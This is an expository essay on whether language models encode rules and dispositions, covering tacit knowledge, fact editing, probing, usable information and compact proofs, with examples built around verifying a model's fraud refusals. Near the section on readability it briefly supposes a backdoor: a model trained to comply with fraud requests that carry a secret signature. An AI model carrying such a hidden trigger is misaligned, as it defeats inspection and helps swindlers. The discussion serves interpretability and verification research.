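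This has observable consequences of the kind Quine asked for. Suppose a speaker has met F in some sentences and a in others, but never the two together. If she has a state for each part, she should understand Fa the first time she hears it, while the memoriser would have to learn it separately. If a stroke leaves the first speaker unable to understand Fa, she should also lose the other nine sentences with F or the other nine with a, whereas the memoriser could lose Fa alone.

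Davies generalized this into a requirement that the speaker's causal structure mirror the theory's derivational structure. Wherever the theory uses one axiom to derive several results, one state must help produce the corresponding responses. He later called this causal systematicity. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) quotes a 1990 passage in which Davies asks whether the system contains "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor" for a given set of responses.

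He defines the property relative to a pattern, so a system can have it for one pattern and lack it for another. A speaker might have one state for each predicate, which stores a memorised list of ten names and the meaning of the sentence that each name forms with that predicate. She would be systematic with respect to predicates but not names. Many such arrangements lie between the two theories that Evans compared, and real systems may well have one of them.

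### Ten kinds of fraud in ten languages

The same grid fits a language model. Suppose the model declines ten kinds of fraud request (forged invoices, fake charity appeals, phishing emails and so on) in each of ten languages. To find out what produces the refusals, an investigator disables one internal state, by changing weights or by changing activations during a run, and tries all 100 requests again.

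| What produces the refusals | What changes when she disables one state |
|---|---|
| A separate cause for each combination | One refusal disappears and 99 remain |
| A cause for each kind of fraud, shared by all languages | Ten refusals disappear, all for one kind |
| A part for each kind and a part for each language, both needed | Ten disappear, for one kind or for one language |
| A single cause for fraud in general | All 100 disappear |

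The analogy with Evans's language isn't perfect. Each of his sentences has its own meaning, so the right response always depends on both the name and the predicate. But a model can decline 100 requests with the same sentence, so a single cause could account for the entire grid.

The arrangement of causes affects how much an investigator can infer from a few tests. Suppose the model has a separate part for recognising each of ten kinds of fraud and another for handling each of ten languages, and a refusal needs one of each. Ten prompts would then be enough to exercise all 20 parts, if each paired a different kind of fraud with a different language, such as invoices in English, charity appeals in Polish and phishing in Swahili. If the model declined all ten, the investigator would have good reason to expect it to refuse the other 90 combinations. If each of the 100 refusals had its own cause,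 the same ten results would leave the other 90 uncertain.

Interventions can also mislead. Suppose the model has 100 separate recognisers, and each sets off the same routine for writing a polite refusal. Disabling the routine would remove all 100 refusals, so the routine is a common cause. But whether the model declines a new kind of fraud depends on the recognisers, which have nothing in common. The investigator therefore needs to trace what triggers the routine as well as what follows from it. She should also test unrelated requests, such as one for a nerve agent. If disabling the routine removes those refusals too, it isn't specific to fraud.

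The investigator can make the opposite mistake when a model has a backup mechanism. If either of two mechanisms is enough to produce a refusal, the model will still refuse when one is disabled, and she could wrongly conclude that the disabled one doesn't contribute. She would have to disable both at once to see the effect, and she may not know that the other one exists.

### Why networks meet the requirement only approximately

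Davies doubted that neural networks could satisfy his requirement. For one mechanism to process a whole family of inputs, those inputs must share a property that engages it. Davies calls this a syntactic property, although it has nothing to do with grammar. In a conventional program, the word "coffee" has the same code wherever it occurs, and that code can start the same routine each time.

Many networks use distributed representation instead, in which each item is a pattern of activation across many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. Budding explains the objection with the word "coffee", which is likely to produce slightly different patterns in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee" because the context differs. No single pattern is present at every mention of coffee, so nothing guarantees that the same mechanism handles them all. Davies concluded in 1989 that descriptions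 of such networks as tacitly knowing a rule are only approximately true.

The quality of the approximation matters more to an inspector than whether it is exact. A state that accounts for 98 of the 100 refusals is still very useful if she knows which two it leaves out, but otherwise she can't rely on it for any particular request.

Schröder's 1998 paper *Knowledge of Rules, Causal Systematicity, and the Language of Thought* objected that Davies's criterion wrongly groups distributed networks with lookup tables. A table fails the criterion because each response has its own entry, and a distributed network fails it because no component deals with one pattern alone. Yet these failures are very different. Unlike a change to one table entry, a change to one weight in a distributed network usually affects many answers slightly. Networks can also answer questions not in their training data, which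 a table can't.

Schröder proposed a revised criterion and linked it to the idea that several dispositions can share one categorical base. Under a revision like this, a network's invoice refusals could have a common cause even if that cause overlaps with the cause of its phishing refusals. But the revision would need a limit, because the complete set of weights plays a part in every response. If that were enough for a common cause, every model would have one for everything it does.

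### Whether a network has separate beliefs

*Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) makes a more radical argument, which starts from what common sense assumes about beliefs and desires. We think that someone can forget where the car keys are and forget nothing else. We also think that a belief or desire can influence behaviour on one occasion and not on another. If Alice wants to send some email and to talk to her research assistant, either desire could lead her to go to the office, but we assume there is a fact about which one did so today. Ramsey and colleagues call these assumptions propositional modularity: beliefs and desires are functionally discrete states, each can be interpreted as being about something, and they cause behaviour.

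To show what a system without such states would be like, they trained a small network, Network A, to judge whether 16 simple sentences were true. Ten were true ("Dogs have fur") and six were false ("Fish have fleas"). The network had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one.

A semantic network, an older kind of model, stores each fact as a labelled node with links to the concepts it involves, so a programmer can delete "cats have paws" without changing anything else. Nobody can do that to Network A, because each weight helps to encode many sentences and the information about each sentence is spread across the weights. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of a particular sentence played a part in a given answer.

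Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B on the same sentences as Network A plus one more, "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and no identifiable part of the difference corresponded to the new sentence. Indefinitely many networks store the information that dogs have fur, and according to Ramsey and colleagues, those networks have nothing in common that a theory of networks could describe.

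Network A is also a small version of Evans's grid. Its sentences combine three animals with seven features, and the training set left out five of the 21 combinations. Ramsey and colleagues report the network's answers to two of those five. It correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales". This is only slight evidence that it had learned something general, since random guessing would get both right one time in four. But Evans thought this sort of evidence would distinguish a speaker who knows the parts from one who has memorised a list, and here it came from a network that supposedly has no separate states for anything.

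Ned Block and Frank Jackson objected to this argument, suggesting that the belief that dogs have fur might be the network's disposition to produce a certain pattern of activation when it receives that sentence. Ramsey and colleagues agreed that this disposition is an enduring state of the network but denied that it is a separate one, because what produces one activation pattern can't be separated from what produces another. In the terms used here, the weights fix each disposition, but the dispositions don't have separate causes.

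Ramsey and colleagues claimed only that if human memory works like Network A, then beliefs as we ordinarily conceive of them don't exist. They conceded that a network might contain some functionally discrete encoding that nobody had yet discovered, and that finding one would seriously undermine their case. In 1990 they could reasonably say that the burden of proof lay with their critics. Much of the later work on the insides of language models can be read as a search for such encodings.

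Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, replied that the argument fails even if nobody finds such an encoding. Ramsey and colleagues argue that because a network has no separate part for a proposition, its representation of that proposition causes nothing. This assumes, without argument, that only a separate part can be a cause. Egan compares beliefs with the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which geneticists treat as one thing with one distinct effect, although the chemical structures that make it up may have no distinct role in biochemistry. She also cites a simple network, built by Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel, in which one can add or delete a single representation even though it is spread across the network.

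Egan seems right that a spread-out state can be a common cause, but her reply gives little help in finding one. She acknowledges that it may not be obvious how to change one representation in a distributed network, and that relations between levels of description in science are rarely tidy. Geneticists could identify the sickle-cell gene partly because they could follow its effects through families. Someone inspecting a language model needs a comparable way to pick out the relevant state from billions of weights, most of which also do other things.

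### Budding's three grades

Budding argues that language models can satisfy a version of Davies's conditions. Like Davies, she distinguishes three ways a system can be related to a rule.

Explicit representation is the strongest form of encoding. An expert system such as Cyc, which stores hand-written facts and rules, answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France because it retrieves a statement that Paris is the capital. Someone with enough access and expertise could find and read that statement.

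Mere conformity is the weakest relation between a system and a rule, and is what Quine meant by fitting. Suppose a network sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly. It conforms to the rule that animals with pointy ears are cats, and it may equally conform to the rule that animals with slitted pupils are cats. A picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils could show which rule describes the network better. But even the better rule would only describe the network's behaviour, not identify anything inside the network that produces it.

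Tacit knowledge lies between the two. The rule isn't written anywhere, but the network contains a structure that the rule describes and that causes the responses. Finding that structure requires a lot of interpretation.

Each of these grades describes a system's relation to a particular rule, so one system can have different grades for different rules. For example, the even-number machine that works from a list represents its answers explicitly but only conforms to the last-digit rule.

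Budding notes that the line between tacit and explicit depends partly on the observer. If researchers need special tools to find a grammatical rule inside a network, the network's knowledge of the rule is tacit in terms of the effort they need, but explicit in the sense that someone could in principle describe and interpret the structure that encodes it. She adds that whether people can describe a structure may depend on their concepts, since a technical vocabulary may have words for it that everyday language lacks. Her account therefore treats a claim about tacit knowledge as a claim about common causes, and leaves open how easily people can interpret those causes.

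Budding answers Davies's objection about coffee by weakening his condition on inputs. She requires only that the model give inputs with similar meanings similar lists of numbers, rather than that the inputs share an identical property. Such inputs lie close together in the space of possible activations and tend to receive similar processing. There is plenty of evidence that language models do this. But closeness alone doesn't establish a common cause, because a network can treat two neighbouring points quite differently. "I'm testing my own bank's security" and "I'm testing your bank's security" are nearly the same sentence, and a model may well answer them differently. Budding accepts that identical pathways are difficult to confirm, so her argument relies mainly on experiments that intervene in the model.

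### Editing a fact

Budding relies on experiments from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, a 2022 paper by Kevin Meng and colleagues. One of the models they studied was GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6 billion weights. They wanted to know where such a model stores a fact like the location of the Eiffel Tower.

Their method for locating facts, causal tracing, starts with a prompt that the model completes correctly, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in". The researchers corrupt the activations until the model no longer answers "Paris". They then restore the original activations a few at a time and record which ones bring the answer back. The most important activations were in the middle layers, in blocks called MLP modules, which process each position in the text separately.

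Meng and colleagues proposed that these modules work like a table of keys and values. The key, k, is the list of numbers that represents "Eiffel Tower" when it reaches the module. The module multiplies it by a table of weights, W, and the result is a value, v, which carries information about the tower:

W k = v

To move the tower to Rome, they calculated a new value, v*, that would make the model answer "Rome". They then changed the weights so that the tower's key, k*, would produce it. In simplified form, the change is

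W′ = W + (v* − W k*) aᵀ

Here a is a list of numbers chosen so that aᵀk* = 1, where aᵀk* means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. For the tower's key, k*, the old value cancels out and v* remains. For any other key k, the change is proportional to aᵀk, so the researchers choose a to make aᵀk small for keys the model often encounters. The method is called rank-one model editing because the whole change is the product of two lists.

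If the module contains a common cause, editing it for one prompt should also change the answers to paraphrases, such as "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to". It should not change unrelated facts, such as the Brandenburg Gate being in Berlin. Meng and colleagues measured both effects. According to Budding, the edits generalised well to paraphrases and had relatively little effect on unrelated facts, though neither result was perfect. She takes this as compelling but preliminary evidence that the module is "a kind of causal common factor".

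The result clearly counts against the model storing a separate answer for each wording of the question. If it did, one answer would have changed while the others stayed the same, as with the memoriser in Evans's example.

This is weaker evidence that the common cause corresponds to the meaning of the questions, because the paraphrases share words as well as meaning. The method calculates the key at the last token of the subject, here the end of "Eiffel Tower", and every paraphrase contains that name. A question about "the iron tower that Paris built for the exhibition of 1889" would be a harder test. The ten-language grid is also a harder test, because a Polish request for a forged invoice shares almost no words with the same request in Swahili.

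An edit can also succeed without showing what was there before it. An engineer could route every call about the Eiffel Tower to a new operator who says "Rome", without knowing which operators had been answering "Paris". The edit's success would show only that all those calls pass through the point where the engineer made the change.

In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues repeated the causal tracing and editing experiments and compared where tracing had located a fact with where an edit succeeded in changing it. Editing other layers often worked about as well, and the tracing results gave almost no guidance on which layer to edit. Budding acknowledges that causal tracing may therefore not reliably locate the common causes she is looking for.

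One explanation is that each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total that later layers read, so a new value inserted at one layer can outweigh an old one from elsewhere. Another possibility, which Budding raises, is that a fact is spread over several layers or that several layers do similar work. Either way, the experiments give better evidence that a common route exists than that the researchers had found the stored fact.

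Budding also warns that a component often contributes to many unrelated decisions, so an edit aimed at one fact may disturb others. Davies called tacit knowledge approximate because of this overlap.

### What later editing work found

Both experiments are several years old and used models far smaller than current ones. In 2023, Meng and colleagues published a successor to the method that spreads each change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once.

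Other groups tested edited models on the consequences of a new fact as well as rewordings of it. For example, if the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, then the mayor of the city where it stands is the mayor of Rome. Zexuan Zhong and colleagues (2023) built a set of questions that each require the model to combine an edited fact with others. Edited models usually repeated the new fact correctly but failed badly at these questions. Roi Cohen and colleagues studied what they call ripple effects and also found that edits often failed to carry over to related facts. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than the methods that changed the weights.

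Edits can also do more damage than the early tests revealed. Wanli Yang and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single edit by the rank-one method sometimes ruined a model's general ability to produce text. In the formula above, this can happen when aᵀk is not small enough for other keys. Junfeng Fang and colleagues later reduced the problem by restricting each change to directions that have almost no effect on a large sample of other keys, which allowed many more edits before the model deteriorated.

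These findings suggest that the state that an edit changes is a common cause of a fairly narrow family of responses. The family includes answers to many differently worded questions about where the tower is, but not everything that a person who believed it was in Rome would say. Evans expected tacit knowledge in people to be similarly narrow in its effects. He denied that it amounts to belief, partly because a belief can combine with any other belief in any context, while a speaker uses her tacit knowledge of grammar for little except understanding and producing sentences. So Budding may be right that language models have tacit knowledge, even if the edited models don't believe that the tower is in Rome.

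The failures don't prove that the model's original knowledge was equally narrow. Before the edit, the model may have had one state that served all these purposes, and the edit may have masked only some of its effects. Or the model may have learned the tower's location several times, storing it in different places for different uses. The two possibilities need different repairs, and an investigator who only looks at which answers changed can't tell them apart.

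Dispositions such as refusing fraud are harder to locate than facts. A statement about the Eiffel Tower usually includes the tower's name, which gives researchers an obvious place to look for a key. A request for help with fraud may contain no word that identifies it as one, so researchers who study refusals and other traits have instead looked for shared directions in a model's activations.

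## Short descriptions, stored information and usable information

Calling a direction, or any other structure inside a model, a compact basis requires a way to measure how short a description is. The most general measure is Kolmogorov complexity, which Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1965. The complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program can do much better than listing them in full.

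The choice of programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x. No program can compute K(x) for every x, but the length of any program that prints x is an upper limit on K(x).

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) lists Kolmogorov complexity with two other measures of an explanation's simplicity: parsimony, the number of entities it mentions, and conciseness, its length in bits as written, given some background theory. These measures can rank the same explanations differently. For example, "The fraud circuit caused the refusal" mentions only one entity, even if it takes a million numbers to specify the circuit.

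### Why length alone is not enough

Let P be a range of prompts, such as all prompts of exactly 20 tokens, and let D be the list of a model's responses to them. If the weights θ and the range P are given, D has a very short description: "run the model on every prompt in P and print the results". In symbols,

K(D | θ, P) ≤ c,

where c is the length of the code that runs the network. The limit is the same for every disposition of every model that uses this code, so it can't mark out the dispositions that have a compact basis.

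We could count the weights as part of the description. GPT-J's weights take up about 10^11 bits at 16 bits each, which is still far shorter than a list of its responses to every 20-token prompt. An untrained network has an even shorter description. A pseudo-random generator fills in its weights from a seed, so the seed and a few kilobytes of code describe everything it would output. If length were all that mattered, the dispositions of this network, which produces gibberish, would be more compactly encoded than those of any trained model.

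These descriptions don't help an inspector, because the only obvious way to use them is to run every case. A better measure would have to count the work of using a description as well as its length.

### Measures that count computing time

Leonid Levin's measure, Kt, adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of |p| + log₂ t, over all programs p that print x,

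where |p| is the length of p in bits and t is the number of steps it takes. Doubling the running time costs one bit. Suppose one program for x has 10,000 bits and takes 2^60 steps, and another has 10,030 bits and takes 2^20. Kolmogorov complexity favours the first because it is shorter, but Kt favours the second, by 10,050 to 10,060.

The logarithm comes from the time a search takes. Someone who can recognise x but has no program that produces it could try every possible program, halving the time she gives a program for each extra bit of its length. She would find x after roughly 2^Kt steps. Kt therefore reflects both the time needed to find a program by blind search and the time needed to run it.

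Kt gives too little weight to running time, though. Testing 10^100 prompts at a trillion operations each would take 10^112 steps, which nobody will ever carry out, but this adds only 372 bits to Kt, about as many as a line of ordinary text takes up.

Charles Bennett's logical depth, which he proposed in 1988, measures computing time separately from description length. The depth of a string is the running time of its shortest program, or of the fastest program within a few bits of the shortest. The few extra bits are allowed because a slightly longer program may be far faster. A string is deep if it has a short description but takes a long time to compute from it. A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. A million coin tosses are also shallow, because their shortest program just copies them out.

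Depth gives an inspector a better warning than Kt, but both measure how hard it is to produce all of x, and she usually wants only to answer a question about x. For example, she can tell from the rule whether the last-digit machine ever lights its lamp for two numbers in a row, without working out any of the thousand responses. The length of a proof of the answer is closer to what she needs to measure.

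### A short rule with no known shortcut

Rule 30 shows how little a short rule may reveal. It is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all change together according to a fixed rule. Each cell is 0 or 1, and its next value depends on itself and its two neighbours:

| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New centre | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

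The bottom row, read as a binary number, is 30. If the first row is a single 1 surrounded by zeros, the next three rows are 111, 11001 and 1101111. The column starting at that first 1 begins 1, 1, 0, 1 and then looks random. It never becomes periodic in the first billion steps, and 50.0025 per cent of its cells over those steps are 1.

*Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (Wolfram, 2019) offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about this column. One is whether finding the nth cell always takes computation at least proportional to n. Running the rule directly takes about n² updates, or a trillion for the millionth cell. Nobody has published a method whose computation grows more slowly than n, or a proof that no such method exists.

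Some other automata do have shortcuts. Wolfram gives an example, with a slightly larger neighbourhood, whose centre column is the Thue–Morse sequence. Its nth term is 1 if n has an odd number of 1s in binary, and 0 otherwise. A million is 11110100001001000000 in binary, which has seven 1s, so the term is 1. A machine that reads the digits one at a time needs only two states for this, "odd so far" and "even so far". According to *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026), a machine that reads n from its lowest digit upwards would need at least 8,191 states to produce Rule 30's centre column. That rules out shortcuts that use small machines of this kind, but it leaves open Wolfram's question about how much computation is needed to find the nth term.

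In 1995, Simon Plouffe found a way to calculate a distant binary digit of π without calculating all the earlier ones. Until the 1990s, mathematicians had assumed that no such shortcut existed for digits of π. Calculating the nth binary digit this way still takes effort at least proportional to n.

An inspector may also be able to prove something general about a system whose individual steps she can't predict. Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, proves that if the starting row has a finite, nonzero number of 1s, no column ever settles permanently on a single value. The proof covers infinitely many future steps in a few pages, without running them. It doesn't show the value of any particular cell, or whether the centre column eventually repeats a more complicated pattern.

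A language model could have a disposition like this. Suppose an inspector found that a model handles borderline requests by writing out the likely harms and benefits and complying if the benefits seem greater. This procedure would be a common cause with a short description. She might be able to prove from the description that the model never complies before it finishes weighing the harms and benefits. But to find out whether it would help a particular novelist with a scene about forgery, she might have to let it write out its three-page assessment.

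### Why "the information is in there" is a weak claim

Researchers often look for properties in a model's activations rather than in its weights. If a probe can tell from the activations whether a request is fraudulent, they may say that the model encodes that property. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) showed that such a claim can mean very little.

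They measured information in Claude Shannon's sense. Let T be a property, such as whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence, and let R be the activations. The information that R contains about T is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the average uncertainty about T, in bits, for someone who knows only how common each value of T is. H(T | R) is the average uncertainty that remains once they also know R.

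The network computes R from the sentence, S. The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem, implies that computing something from S cannot add information about T, so I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S). If every sentence produces different activations, S can in principle be recovered from R, so the two quantities are equal. Pimentel and colleagues consider the assumption that activations differ mild, because there are vastly more possible lists of numbers than sentences.

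So the activations contain exactly as much information about fraud as the request itself. The argument doesn't depend on training, so it also applies to an untrained network, provided that the network keeps different requests distinct. It also applies to the model's own behaviour. At temperature zero, and rounding aside, the weights determine the response to each prompt, so information about whether the model will refuse is "in" the prompt before the model processes any of it.

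Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can build, however complex, because it gives the best estimate of I(T; R). They added that researchers would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the network. They also called for a rigorous definition of how easily the property can be extracted, which is what researchers usually want to know, but did not offer one.

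The same issue affected its own experiments. The team compared BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, with a simple table with one entry per word, which ignores context. BERT's activations identify the word, so in theory they must contain at least as much information about its part of speech as the table does. Yet in six of the eleven languages, the estimate for BERT was slightly lower. The team attributed this to the difficulty of training good probes on limited data, so even these estimates partly reflected how easy the information was to extract. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) later built limited data into the definition of information, and information defined this way doesn't obey the data-processing inequality.

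### Information that a limited reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had by then proposed a definition that takes the reader's limits into account. They start from a class V of prediction methods that the reader may use, such as all linear probes. Each method f takes an observation x and assigns a probability to every possible value y. The uncertainty that remains after seeing X is the average penalty that the best method in the class would incur:

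H_V(Y | X) = the smallest average of −log₂ f[x](y), over all f in V.

H_V(Y | ∅) is the same quantity when the reader sees nothing and can only guess from how common each value is. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

Suppose half the requests in a test set are fraudulent. A reader who sees nothing has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a given request is fraudulent. If the best method in V always gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, the remaining uncertainty is −log₂ 0.9, or 0.15 bits, so the usable information is 0.85 bits. If no method in V can do better than even odds, the usable information is zero.

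The amount of usable information depends on V, even for the same activations. Suppose two activations, a and b, are independently equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a property holds when exactly one of them is 1. A linear probe, which converts a weighted sum of the activations into a probability, can do no better than guessing, so it gets 0 usable bits. A probe that can also multiply a by b gets the full bit. If V includes every possible method, usable information equals Shannon information.

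Computation can also increase usable information. If the next layer of the network computes whether exactly one of a and b is 1 and stores the answer in a third activation, a linear probe on that layer gets the full bit. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message whose public key is known. In Shannon's sense, the encrypted message contains as much information about the sender's plans as the original text, but someone with limited computing power can use almost none of it. Decrypting the message makes the plans readable without adding any Shannon information.

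The idea of usable information better explains what a network's layers achieve. Layers may rearrange the information in a request into a form that later layers, or an inspector, can use, but they don't add facts about the request. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which activations hold a property in such a convoluted form that the total information is high but the usable information is low.

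Usable information is an average, so it can hide rare cases that an inspector cares about. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) also describes a version for single cases, which can be negative. In the test set above, a probe that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.1 leaves its reader 2.3 bits worse off on that request than if she had ignored the activations. A few such requests would barely change the average, but they could be the ones a swindler uses.

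### How much of the work the probe does

A powerful probe may succeed because it has learned to solve the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes checking for this with a control task, which assigns a random part of speech to each word in the vocabulary and uses it wherever the word occurs, so "cat" might always count as an adverb. English grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The paper defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

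They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe identified the real parts of speech with 97.2 per cent accuracy and the random ones with 71.2 per cent, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3 per cent on the real task and 92.8 per cent on the random one, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's high accuracy on the real task was therefore much weaker evidence than the linear probe's that ELMo had organised words by part of speech.

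Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured the probe's share of the work in bits. In their set-up, Alice has the activations and the correct label for each word, while Bob has only the activations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She can send him a probe, and then whatever extra information he needs to correct its predictions:

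total length = bits for the probe + Σ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label for the ith word. If the activations already sort words by part of speech, a simple probe is enough and the message is short. If the probe has to memorise a long list, Alice must pay to send the list.

On ELMo's lowest layer, the probe scored 96.3 per cent on the random labels and 93.7 per cent on the real ones, but the message for the random labels took 267,000 bits, compared with 163,000 for the real ones. When Voita and Titov varied the design of the probe on that layer, accuracy gave the wrong ranking in eight of ten designs, while message length gave the right one in all ten. They got similar results with another code, in which Alice never sends the probe. She sends the labels in batches, and she and Bob both retrain the same probe after each batch. Labels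 that follow a clear pattern take few bits to send this way because the probe learns the pattern from a few examples.

In description-length probing, a short message shows that a property's labels are easy to read from the activations. It doesn't show that the network has a short description or that the property has a compact basis, because a simple probe may rely on activations that took billions of weights to compute.

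Pimentel and colleagues also criticised control tasks, objecting that maximising selectivity penalises memorisation, even though knowing a language involves memorising many words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the model. The probe scored 74.48 per cent on random labels, which made it look like the least selective in the study, but a comparison with randomised models suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption behind control tasks that activations cannot help with random labels. Activations can help, because they identify the word.

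Researchers still use control tasks, but now design them to test for the specific shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether inserting an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will make the model succeed at a task. States from early in the reasoning work more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The paper scores probes by how often they rank a success above a failure, where 0.5 is chance. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, so they were detecting something besides position.

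*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, goes further and treats high selectivity as a sign that activations genuinely encode a property. But a control task can rule out only the shortcut it was designed for, and it does not show whether the model uses the property.

### Information that the model uses

A probe might detect fraud perfectly in a model that refuses requests only because they contain certain phrases. The model could have learned the fraud signal while learning to predict text, since swindlers' emails have a distinctive style. Erasing the signal would not stop the refusals, so an inspector who relied on the probe would be wrong about which requests the model declines.

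The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* borrows from philosophy the distinction between a representation's vehicle and its content. The vehicle is the thing inside a system that does the representing, such as a pattern of activations, and the content is what it represents, such as the presence of a dog. For living things, the essay counts something as content only if the organism both tracks it and uses it to guide behaviour. A successful probe is evidence of tracking, but testing for use requires intervening on the vehicle.

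In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues ran such a test on BERT. They removed the directions in its activations from which a linear probe could read a grammatical property, and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting missing words. For comparison, they also removed the same number of random directions. The probe's accuracy on a property poorly predicted how much removing that property hurt the model. The test has limits, because removing a direction can damage other information along it, and a linear method leaves behind anything the model stores non-linearly.

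Conversely, a model may use a property that a linear probe cannot find, because the model's later layers are not restricted to linear methods. A failed probe is then evidence about what the probe's class V can extract, and the property may still affect the model's output.

### Whether readability is a fact about the model

One objection to the dependence on V is that readability seems to be a fact about inspectors, which makes it an odd part of what "encoded in the weights" means. An inspector who buys a faster computer may become able to read a disposition that was unreadable before, even though the weights haven't changed.

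But usable information is a fact about the model as well as the reader. Salt dissolves in water and hardly at all in oil, so "soluble" is incomplete until we name the solvent, and "readable" is incomplete until we name the reader. Once we fix the class V, the range of prompts and the property, the usable information is a definite number, and changing the weights can change it.

The reply works only if we restrict which readers count. Otherwise, we could choose a class V that contains the model's own forward pass. That reader could predict every response by running the model on the prompt, so every disposition would be perfectly readable. To exclude this, we have to penalize readers for their size, as Voita and Titov do, and also for their running time. We should also fix the class before anyone examines the model, since one can always design a reader around a known answer.

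Some dependence on the reader would remain even then. Suppose a developer trains a model to comply with any fraud request that carries a valid digital signature. Two inspectors have the same weights, computers and training, but only one has the signing key. She can produce a request that brings out the disposition in seconds, while her colleague might search for the rest of his life without finding one. The disposition and its common cause are the same in both cases. If the second inspector said he had found no such disposition, he would be honest, but we would learn very little about the model from his report.

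## Proofs and explanations shorter than testing every case

A mathematical proof can establish more than a failed search for a disposition, because it covers every input in a stated range, including those nobody has tried. Testing every input also counts as a proof, but a language model has too many possible inputs for this to be feasible. An inspector who understands how a network produces its answers may be able to prove something about all its possible answers with much less work.

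Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using networks small enough to also test on every input and compare the results.

### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Their method has two parts. One is a computer program, the verifier C, which reads a network's weights θ and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument, written once, that for any weights at all this number is no higher than the network's true accuracy:

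C(θ) ≤ accuracy(θ).

The researchers design C around their explanation of the network. If the explanation implies that some part of the network hardly matters, C assumes that the part does as much harm as it could, instead of computing what it does for each input. If the explanation is right, this assumption only slightly reduces the number C returns. If it is wrong, C returns a low number, which is still a correct lower bound.

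A verifier that always returns zero is correct and requires no computation, but it is useless. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy and requires the most computation. Gross and colleagues looked for verifiers between these extremes. They measured proof length by the number of arithmetic operations the verifier performs, since the accompanying argument is short by comparison.

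### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks, each from different random starting weights, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible sequences. Each network is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, with only one layer and 8,320 weights. It has a single attention head, a component that brings information from earlier positions in the sequence to the current one. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

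An attention head gives each number in the sequence a share of its attention, and its output is an average of what it copies from each position, weighted by those shares. In these networks a number's share depends almost entirely on its size, and increasing a number by one multiplies its share relative to the others by about 3.4. In the sequence 12, 30, 47, 5, the number 47 gets about a billion times the share of 30, so the head copies almost nothing else. A sequence such as 46, 46, 47, 46 is much harder, but 47 still gets about 53 per cent of the attention.

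The evidence for this explanation comes from the weights. The scores that determine attention form a 64-by-64 table, with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number it might attend to. Gross and colleagues split the table into a sum of simple patterns. The strongest pattern, which rises with the size of the number attended to and does not depend on the last number, was about 620 times as strong as the next. Deleting the part of the scores that depends on a number's position hardly changed accuracy. The copying is less reliable for numbers below about 7, but only one sequence in 7,000 contains nothing larger.

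These networks produce millions of answers by the same mechanism, attending mostly to the largest number and copying it. The proofs test how much of the case-by-case checking this one-sentence description can replace.

The proof that gives a good guarantee with the least computation relies on the fact that the head's output is an average. For the earlier sequence 12, 30, 47, 5, Gross and colleagues prove that if the network outputs 47 for every simpler sequence that combines 47 and the final 5 with just one of the other numbers, then it also outputs 47 for the sequence that contains both. The verifier therefore needs to check only combinations of the largest number, the last number and one other, assuming the least favourable order for each. There are at most 64³ (262,144) of these combinations. The verifier also computes the network's tables once and looks up entries in them instead of running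 the whole network each time. The team calls this the cubic proof because the computation it requires grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

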